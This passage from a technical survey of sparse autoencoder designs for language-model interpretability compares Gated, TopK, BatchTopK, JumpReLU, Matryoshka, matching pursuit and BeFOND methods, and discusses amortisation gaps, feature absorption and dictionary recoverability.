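Much of a large dictionary can go unused. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents active. This measure may slightly overstate the problem, since a latent that works properly but represents something extremely rare could count as dead.

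The trained encoder makes it hard for an unused latent to recover. An input that leaves a ReLU latent inactive changes neither the latent's encoder weights nor its decoder column, so a latent that is inactive for every input stops learning. In sparse coding with an L1 penalty, by contrast, an unused basis function can become active again whenever its overlap with the residual exceeds λ.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents so that their encoder weights matched inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead started training with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detected the same direction it wrote. They also added a second loss, which trained the most promising dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without any such measures, but only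 7% were dead in the dictionary of 16 million latents, which they trained with both measures.

### Gated SAEs and shrinkage

Most later designs keep the linear decoder and the squared error but control sparsity differently. Gated SAEs address the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an encoder both selects which latents are active and estimates how large they are, and that only the selection needs a sparsity penalty.

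Their encoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent, a gate πᵢ and a magnitude mᵢ:

πᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + gᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ).

The latent's activation is mᵢ if πᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. Both numbers use the same encoder direction, wᵢ, so the design adds only two parameters per latent, a scale rᵢ and an extra offset. The loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ) + ½‖x − x̂′‖²,

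where x̂′ is a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate values by a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty applies to the gate values and leaves the magnitudes free to fit the data. The third term is necessary because gradient descent can't learn through an on-off switch, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. It trains the gates by requiring their values to give a good reconstruction as well.

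Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It removed the overall shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents as a standard SAE to reconstruct comparably well. Each training step takes up to 50% more computation, so the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the experiments, most of the improvement came from better directions and only a small part from correcting the magnitudes, so the L1 penalty had also been distorting the dictionary. A blind comparison by human raters did not establish that either design's latents were more interpretable.

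### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE, based on a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

a = TopK(W(x − b)).

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. This is the older formulation of dictionary learning that limits L0 instead of penalising activity. No penalty shrinks the surviving latents towards zero. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly, instead of training repeatedly with different values of λ to get the sparsity they want.

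With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE at the same sparsity, and about as well as a Gated SAE. Its advantage over the standard SAE grew with dictionary size. When Gao and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions, TopK harmed the model's predictions less than a standard SAE with the same reconstruction error.

The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, although some tokens plausibly need more than others. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, fixes only the average. If a batch contains B inputs, it keeps the B × k largest values in the whole batch, wherever they occur. Suppose that there are four latents and two inputs, one simple and one complex:

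| Rule | Kept from 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | Kept from 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all four | all four |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 |

TopK keeps the weak value of 0.4 and discards 1.2. BatchTopK does the reverse with the same total number of active latents. BatchTopK's code for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward after training. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the library therefore converts trained BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs, which encode each input separately.

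### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent. If zᵢ is the value that the encoder computes before thresholding, then

aᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

In the table, a threshold of 1 for every latent would keep the same values as BatchTopK. The number of active latents can vary between inputs, and a value above its threshold keeps its full size.

The L0 cut-off in Rehn and Sommer's network, √(2λ), acts as a JumpReLU threshold. The soft threshold for L1, restricted to non-negative values, is a ReLU with an offset of −λ. So changing from ReLU to JumpReLU corresponds to changing from an L1 penalty to an L0 penalty, at least when latents don't overlap.

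The training loss uses L0 explicitly:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀,

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of active latents. The count has the same flaw as an on-off gate, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged. Training therefore substitutes an artificial slope near each threshold, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. Decode Research recommends at least 2 billion tokens for this version. Anthropic uses a variant that replaces the count with a tanh curve, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off. It is somewhat easier to train but has more settings to choose. The curve levels off for large activations, as the penalty −exp(−x²) did in 1996, so it puts little pressure on latents that are already strongly active.

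Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the encoder of a Gated SAE is a JumpReLU encoder with threshold cᵢ − exp(rᵢ)gᵢ. The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction, so the gate opens exactly when the magnitude's value before the ReLU exceeds that threshold. The two designs differ mainly in how they are trained.

### Matryoshka SAEs and splitting

A more accurate penalty on the number of active latents doesn't make the latents match the features people have in mind. One latent for a combination of two properties adds less to the penalty than two separate latents do. As a dictionary grows, many specialised latents can therefore replace a general one, or the general latent can remain but fail to activate on inputs that a specialised latent covers, which researchers call absorption.

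Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to protect general latents. Bussmann and colleagues introduced them in 2025. The design puts the latents in a fixed order and asks several nested groups of them to reconstruct the input on their own. If x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss adds up the errors for several values of m:

Σₘ ½‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖².

In an example from Decode Research, the groups contain the first 4,096, the first 8,192 and all 16,384 latents. The smallest group has to cover the input without the specialised latents that come later, so its latents must be broad. The BatchTopK rule usually enforces sparsity.

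For Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, Shi and colleagues report that the absorption score fell from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity on a test that uses the first letters of words. The share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. The improvement is large, but it concerns one kind of feature. In models trained on board games, where researchers know some of the true features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs. The nesting is also based on the assumption that general features should come first, and a language model may not organise its features that way. Training also takes longer, and Decode Research warns against making the smallest group very narrow.

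### Designs in use in 2026

Decode Research lists BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK as state of the art, and labels the standard L1, TopK and Gated designs as legacy. It considers BatchTopK easy to train and JumpReLU possibly better but harder to get right. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. Recent research uses the same three state-of-the-art designs for comparison. One example is *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Olshausen co-authored.

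These labels make the ranking look more certain than it is. Shi and colleagues point out that published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in dictionary size, how they measure accuracy and how they handle dead latents.

All three current designs control L0 instead of using an L1 penalty. The convexity of L1 helps mainly in searching for the best code. An SAE doesn't do that search, so it can use L0, the more literal measure of sparseness. But without the search, there is no guarantee that its encoder has chosen the best combination of latents.

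## What is lost when an encoder replaces the minimisation?

For a given dictionary, a full search would find the code with the lowest energy. An encoder that computes the code in a single pass can at best match that energy, and the shortfall is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) defines it as the difference between the best codes an SAE encoder can predict and the best codes an unrestricted algorithm could find.

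On synthetic data, where the true features are known, researchers can also check how well each method recovers them. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers pair each true feature with a learned one to get the best overall match, then average the correlations. A score of 1 is perfect. Some papers apply MCC to the codes and others to the dictionary directions, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

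### Why one projection is not enough

Each latent in a standard SAE depends only on the input's projection onto a single direction. O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions, even if the codes are recoverable in principle.

Suppose that a network represents N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and that any two features can be active together. Let tᵢⱼ be the value that latent i computes, before the ReLU, when feature j alone is active with strength 1. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

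1. When only feature i is active, latent i must output 1, so tᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When features i and j are both active, latent i must still output 1. Its value before the ReLU is the sum tᵢᵢ + tᵢⱼ, so tᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Repeating this for every pair makes the table of values an N × N identity matrix, which has rank N.
4. The inputs have only M dimensions, so the rank of the table can't exceed M, which is a contradiction.

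For example, three features could lie in a plane with directions 120° apart. If coefficients can't be negative and at most two features are active, every point in the plane has exactly one code, which is also the non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm. But the three directions add up to zero, so t₁₂ + t₁₃ = −1, where t₁ⱼ is what feature j adds to latent 1's input. So a latent that outputs 1 for feature 1 alone can't output 1 both when feature 2 is also active and when feature 3 is. It could output 0.5 in each case, or 1 with feature 2 and 0 with feature 3.

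The theorem is a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, whereas earlier work had shown that shallow autoencoders can recover most codes drawn from suitable random distributions if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The proof shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is on typical inputs.

Vafaii and colleagues generalised the result in 2026. They assumed that each feature is independently either present or absent and that the input contains Gaussian noise, and asked whether an encoder could compute the exact probability that a feature is present. With two features, the log-odds of feature 1 increase fastest in the direction

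φ₁ − c(x)φ₂,

where c(x) is how much less probable feature 2 becomes if feature 1 is present rather than absent. If the input leaves no doubt about feature 2, c(x) is close to zero. If feature 2 is uncertain and the two directions overlap, c(x) can be large. The direction that matters therefore changes with the input, while an encoder's projection has a fixed direction. No function applied after the projection can fix this, however complicated it is.

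This version applies to any feature whose direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another feature's, even when there are no more features than dimensions. Without noise, a single matrix could separate two overlapping features exactly, as in the earlier two-function example.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the problem with rain, which wets both the lawn and the roof, and a sprinkler, which wets only the lawn. Each has a prior probability of 10%. They compared two inputs with the same wet lawn. In one, the reading from the roof is halfway between wet and dry, and in the other the roof is wet:

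| Method | Rain, roof unclear | Sprinkler, roof unclear | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Iterative inference | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best single projection | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The fitted encoder partly reproduces explaining away by giving roof wetness a negative weight when it estimates the sprinkler. But the weight is the same for every input, so the encoder underestimates the sprinkler when the roof reading is unclear. When the roof is wet, all its estimates are still close to the exact values.

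The iterative method is not exact either, because it treats the two causes as independent given the evidence. Vafaii and colleagues proved that it eventually beats every single-projection encoder on average if the features are weak enough relative to the noise. With stronger features, the search can settle in one of several local minima, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Their proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a latent is active depends on the values of all the others, so its output isn't a function of one projection. The latents in TopK compete only by rank, since TopK doesn't subtract what one latent has already explained from the evidence for another. The rank argument still rules out perfect recovery with TopK, because the first three steps require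 only that a latent that survives the ranking keeps its linear value.

### Testing more powerful encoders

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than an SAE on the MCC of the codes. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer beat the standard encoder by nearly 10%, and optimising the codes separately for each input did better still.

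They then trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from GPT-2 Small. A language model described 500 latents from each method, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. The median F1 score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the locally competitive algorithm, but 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer.

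This result weakens one argument for simple encoders, which is that more powerful ones might find unnatural features. It doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' concern, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the language model doesn't use it. The result also doesn't support iterative inference as such. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the locally competitive algorithm's score to poor tuning, which is plausible but untested.

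### Running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary

If the encoder is the main problem, replacing it with a proper search should help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time. They used a random matrix to mix the features into fewer dimensions, such as 47 for 100 features.

Another test used unfamiliar combinations of features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A method that had learned which features usually occur together, instead of what each one looks like, would do badly.

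After training several kinds of SAE, they kept each SAE's dictionary fixed and computed codes with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's own output. They compared these codes with those from a dictionary learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates, and with those from the true dictionary:

| Dictionary | Method of inference | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
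| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, 0.83 on new ones |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary limits recovery. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones (1 means identical), which is too low for any inference method to make up for.

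The third row applies only to the smaller problems. Dictionary learning with FISTA also failed with 10,000 features, where its score fell to about 0.3, so replacing the encoder throughout training did not fully solve the problem either.

Some details suggest that the SAEs were poorly trained, which would make the comparison less informative about encoders in general. In some tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of their latents, so their codes were not sparse. The sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.0001 in SAE training but 0.1 in FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried a wide range of penalties for FISTA and found little improvement, but this doesn't show what the SAEs would have learned with a stronger penalty. The JumpReLU SAE also got worse with more data, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

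The TopK SAE, which enforces sparsity directly, was an exception. With 100 features, it learned a good dictionary, which had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true one, and FISTA on that dictionary scored about 0.87 even on new combinations. But only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct, so much of the remaining loss came from the encoder.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried dictionary learning with FISTA on Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 latents. Across eight text-classification tasks, a classifier using the FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the language model's raw activations. FISTA outperformed TopK on all eight tasks. These tasks don't test unfamiliar combinations, where FISTA had its clearest advantage on synthetic data.

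### Matching pursuit SAEs

Another approach trains the SAE in the usual way but builds a search into the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) used matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one basis function at a time. Their SAE has no separate encoder weights. It runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of rounds, and gradient descent updates the dictionary by backpropagating through them.

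Matching pursuit is proposed as an encoder for features that are correlated or form a hierarchy. A standard encoder compares all latents with the whole input at once, which works well only if their directions are nearly perpendicular. Matching pursuit chooses latents in rounds, comparing them each time with the part of the input not yet reconstructed, so two similar latents don't both encode the same content. Early rounds tend to pick out broad features, and later rounds add finer ones. Users can also change the number of rounds after training to get a sparser or more detailed code.

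The drawback is that the algorithm sets each coefficient before it has found the others. Suppose two basis functions have an overlap of 0.6 and the true coefficients are 1 and 0.5. The first round gives the first function a coefficient of 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, which includes part of the second function's contribution. The second round then gives the second function a coefficient of only 0.32. FISTA avoids this error by adjusting both coefficients together, although its L1 penalty shrinks them.

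David Chanin tested matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (December 2025). These SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the standard designs but did worse at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a property of the text. They also showed more absorption and took much longer to train. Chanin recommended against them as a first choice for practical interpretability work.

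Better inference could contribute to absorption, because once a specialised latent has explained an input, the residual may contain too little to activate a more general one. Explaining away can suppress a second latent whether it is a spurious match or a broader concept that people would want to see active.

Tests on other SAEs also gave mixed results. According to Vafaii and colleagues, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) found that refining the codes of BatchTopK SAEs with extra ISTA iterations improved reconstruction but barely changed probing scores. However, iterative inference made probing more selective on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model.

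### How BeFOND works

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, including Olshausen, published BeFOND, a method that removes the encoder and changes how the dictionary learns. It treats each feature as either present or absent, with probability rᵢ that feature i is present. Its energy replaces the L1 penalty with a KL divergence that penalises departures from each feature's expected frequency. A constant β sets this penalty's strength, much as λ does in E.

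Inference adjusts uᵢ, the log-odds corresponding to rᵢ. With noise of variance 1, the rule is

duᵢ/dt = φᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ)rⱼ − ½‖φᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰),

where uᵢ⁰ is the prior log-odds. The first two terms are the familiar drive and competition, as in the locally competitive algorithm. The third acts as a threshold, since adding a whole basis function to the reconstruction lowers the squared error only if its overlap with the residual exceeds half its squared length. The last term pulls the log-odds back towards the prior.

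This rule is a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. An ordinary gradient step on uᵢ would include an extra factor of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ). For a feature with a probability of 1%, that factor is about 0.01, so the feature's log-odds would change about a hundred times more slowly.

The same idea helps with learning rare features. A basis function normally learns only from inputs where its coefficient is active, so a feature present in one input out of a thousand gets an average update about a thousandth as large as if it were always present. BeFOND corrects for this by multiplying the updates by the inverse of a matrix of how often each pair of features is expected to occur together. For an isolated feature, this amounts to dividing its update by its frequency.

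Vafaii and colleagues proved that rare and common features then learn at exactly the same rate, if the codes stay fixed and the expected frequencies match the actual ones. Under ordinary gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. For features present in 40% and 0.05% of inputs, R is 800.

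Most SAEs are trained with Adam, which rescales updates according to their typical size and so already provides part of the correction. In a simplified analysis with known codes, Vafaii and colleagues found that the bound on this imbalance falls to the square root of the frequency ratio, about 28 in this example.

### Recovery on SynthSAEBench

To test whether these changes improve recovery, Vafaii and colleagues used SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso introduced in 2026. It generates artificial activations from features whose directions and activity are known. Their test used 16,384 features, arranged in a hierarchy of general and specific ones, with nominal frequencies from 0.05% to 40%.

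One test trained 4,096 latents while varying the number of dimensions. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. When the number of dimensions fell from 768 to 384, the MCC of BatchTopK's dictionary fell from about 0.73 to 0.62, while BeFOND's stayed close to 0.80.

The other main test had 768 dimensions and as many latents as true features. Rare F1 in the table measures how accurately each method detects the least frequent quarter of the features. "Tuned" versions include measures against dead latents, a learning rate that decreases near the end of training and a different sparsity target:

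| Method | MCC of the dictionary | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, tuned | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, tuned | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK, tuned | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The mean-field baseline also infers each code iteratively, but it learns its dictionary with Adam instead of the natural gradient.

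BeFOND came first on both measures, but tuning the standard SAEs closed about three quarters to nine tenths of its lead in dictionary recovery. The tuned SAEs still compute each latent from a single projection, so most of the original gap came from how they were trained, not from a limit of their encoders. About half of the latents in the untuned JumpReLU SAE were dead. The remaining gap is larger for rare features, especially with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Each tuned result comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

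### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They measured disentanglement, which is how well an intervention on the latents changes one attribute while leaving others alone, and single-feature probing, which is how well one latent predicts a property of the text. With 524,288 latents, the results were as follows:

| Method | Training tokens | Disentanglement | Single-feature probing |
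|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.748 | 0.773 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.685 | 0.751 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.756 | 0.774 |

BeFOND's advantage is substantial in disentanglement, where it had the highest score at every dictionary size tested, but much smaller in probing. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, BeFOND scored 0.817 and BatchTopK 0.814. With dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the best Gemma Scope SAEs were slightly ahead of BeFOND on single-feature probing.

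Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised BeFOND's probing score by 0.018, compared with about 0.006 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. This may be because BeFOND's learning rule helps the additional latents capture rarer features, but nobody can check this directly because Gemma's true features are unknown.

Training took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. Computing each code also takes repeated steps, ten in the main evaluation. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while disentanglement generally improved with more steps.

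Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing score after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But the ordinary BatchTopK SAE also came close to Gemma Scope's scores with only 50 million tokens, so much of this reduction isn't specific to BeFOND. The comparison is more informative about disentanglement, where Gemma Scope scored 0.07 lower than BeFOND despite having 160 times as much training data, which more than offsets the difference in compute per token.

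### Whether the findings conflict

Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoders only after the SAEs had finished training, so their results are weaker evidence against better inference than they seem. Because the dictionary is fitted to the encoder's codes during training, an encoder that activates the wrong latents also gives the dictionary the wrong directions. FISTA then has to use those directions. Poor inference can therefore cause a poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards can't separate their effects.

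One of BeFOND's ablations, experiments that remove part of a method, supports this explanation. Vafaii and colleagues trained versions with and without competition between latents on synthetic data with 256 dimensions. The MCC of the dictionary was 0.28 without competition and 0.69 when overlapping latents suppressed each other, so changing only how the latents interacted during inference greatly changed the directions they learned.

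However, the tuned SAEs show that a single-pass encoder can learn a fairly good dictionary without this competition. The ablation removed competition from a model designed to rely on it, while an SAE's encoder can learn weights that partly compensate for the lack of competition. The amortisation gap is real, but the low scores of the SAEs that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probably overstate it.

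Chanin's findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that better inference leads to better features. Matching pursuit includes explaining away and recovered the synthetic features well, yet it did worse than standard SAEs at probing a real language model. The mean-field baseline likewise beat the untuned SAEs on SynthSAEBench but had the lowest scores on Gemma with 524,288 latents. Success on this synthetic test is therefore weak evidence that a method will find useful features in a language model.

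BeFOND is the exception among these iterative methods, and it is unclear which of its changes is responsible. On synthetic data, the full method reached a dictionary MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates, while versions with ordinary gradient learning were still below that after 100,000. This suggests that the learning rule is responsible, but Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately. The mean-field model also reached 0.78 on the same task when trained with Adam, so the comparison with plain gradient descent overstates BeFOND's advantage over the way researchers usually train SAEs.

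David Klindt co-wrote the O'Neill, Barin-Pacela and Vafaii papers, and Chanin co-wrote both the BeFOND paper and the benchmark it uses. With this overlap, the studies are unlikely to disagree because researchers misunderstood one another's methods, but independent groups have yet to reproduce BeFOND's results. A useful next experiment would combine a single-pass encoder with BeFOND's learning rule on Gemma. A high score would mean that most of the benefit is available without slower inference.

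## When does the lowest-energy dictionary match the true features?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, the case for treating latents as features rests partly on theory. The recovery guarantees described earlier assume a known dictionary and concern only the codes. Recovering the dictionary too is harder, but theorems show that it is possible if the data are sparse mixtures of features and the features occur in enough different combinations.

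### Conditions for recovering a dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered inputs that are exact mixtures of at most k out of n basis functions. They assumed that no two codes with at most k active units produce the same input, which is also the condition for unique codes. They also assumed that the data include at least k + 1 inputs, with randomly drawn coefficients, for every combination of k functions. They proved that, with probability 1, any dictionary of n functions that reproduces all these inputs using at most k functions at a time is the true one, apart from the order and scale of its functions.

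The case k = 2 shows why variety matters. Inputs that mix φ₁ and φ₂ lie in one plane, and inputs that mix φ₁ and φ₃ lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction of φ₁. If φ₁ and φ₂ only appeared together, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions within it.

The second condition, as stated, is impractical because it requires more than 10¹⁷ inputs for 192 basis functions with ten active at a time. Olshausen and Field's dictionary settled after about 400,000. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments that succeeded with much less data than their theorem requires. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, later proved that some or all of the true functions can be recovered from noisy data, even if the assumed dictionary is too large.

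A correct dictionary can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer show one learned from image patches that a random matrix had compressed to half their original dimension. Its basis functions look like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovers the familiar Gabor functions, so the codes had captured the right structure.

These uniqueness theorems limit the number of active units directly and don't mention the energy. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analysed E itself, with the L1 penalty and basis functions of length 1. They proved that, given enough inputs, E very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary if the following conditions hold:

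- Each input mixes k functions, and every combination of k is equally likely.
- The active coefficients are uncorrelated, their signs vary like coin tosses, and none is close to zero.
- The overlaps of any function with any k others add up to at most ¼, ignoring signs.
- λ is at most a quarter of the smallest active coefficient, and the noise is weak.

There are further limits on k and the dictionary size. Without noise, the minimum moves arbitrarily close to the true dictionary as λ approaches zero.

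These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and language models probably violate several of them. SAE latents are never negative, so their signs don't vary. The overlap condition is also very strict. In 4,000 dimensions, the overlaps between one random direction and 100 others typically add up to about 1.3.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a good minimum exists. Other minima may have lower energy, and training may end in one of them. Hillar and Sommer also leave open whether training converges. It did on the artificial images of 1996, but it failed on synthetic sparse mixtures, from which Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained inaccurate dictionaries.

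### Absorption

In language, one feature often implies another, which breaks the requirement for variety. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let p be the direction for the general feature, "starts with S", and c the direction for the specific one, "is the word *short*". Suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The input is then p + c for "short" and p for other words that start with S, but never c alone.

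The true dictionary is {p, c}. An alternative is {p, q}, where q = (p + c)/√2 is the joint direction. Both reconstruct both inputs perfectly, with the following costs:

| Input | Active latents with {p, c} | L1 with {p, c} | Active latents with {p, q} | L1 with {p, q} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.414 |

The energy is therefore lower with {p, q}, even though its p latent is inactive on an input that contains p. With λ = 0.1, the lowest energy for p + c is 0.136 with this dictionary and 0.19 with the true one. Neither better inference nor an L0 penalty can correct this, because the wrong dictionary still has the lower minimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof by Lionel Levine that the best possible dictionary for two such nested features is {p, q}.

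The lowest-energy dictionary can differ from the true features even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. Suppose that c appears with p 75% of the time and alone 25% of the time, and that the dictionary contains p, reconstruction is exact and coefficients can be negative. The average L1 penalty for inputs containing c is then 1.75 if the other basis function is c and 1.66 if it is q. The lowest average is 1.62, for a basis function 30° from c towards p. Some tilt from c towards p lowers the penalty whenever c appears with p more than half the time.

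Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and reproduced it with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a mixture of the two. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

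They then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letters of words because the right answers are known. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not respond to "short", while a latent for variants of "short" did. The second latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

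Chanin and colleagues showed by intervention that the language model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than doing the same to any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. No SAE's first-letter latents matched a linear classifier trained on the activations. This evidence all comes from spelling, so it doesn't show how common absorption is for other concepts. But absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example, because the latent could fail to activate in cases that a more specific latent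 covers. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, at least for first letters.

### The wrong number of active latents

Designs that fix the number of active latents can mix features for another reason. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that if this number is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features because doing so improves reconstruction. If it is too high, the SAE finds degenerate solutions that also mix features.

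A small example illustrates both errors. Suppose the inputs p, c and p + c are equally common, and a TopK SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. With the true dictionary, the three error terms add up to 0.5, all of it from p + c. Replacing c with a direction 32° closer to p reduces the total to 0.19. Suppose instead that both latents can be active for every input and coefficients can be negative. Any two directions that aren't parallel then reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, so p and c have no lower error than any other such pair. The true codes use 1.33 latents on average, which is between these two settings.

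Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, as if L0 were a free choice. In this example, the mixed dictionary would look better than the true one on such a plot when only one latent may be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure to help choose L0. In toy models it gave the correct L0, and in language models it agreed with the L0 that gave the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

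There may be no single correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warned against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results also varied from letter to letter.

### Different latents from the same data

If training reliably found a unique true dictionary, repeating it from a different random start would give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same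 partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

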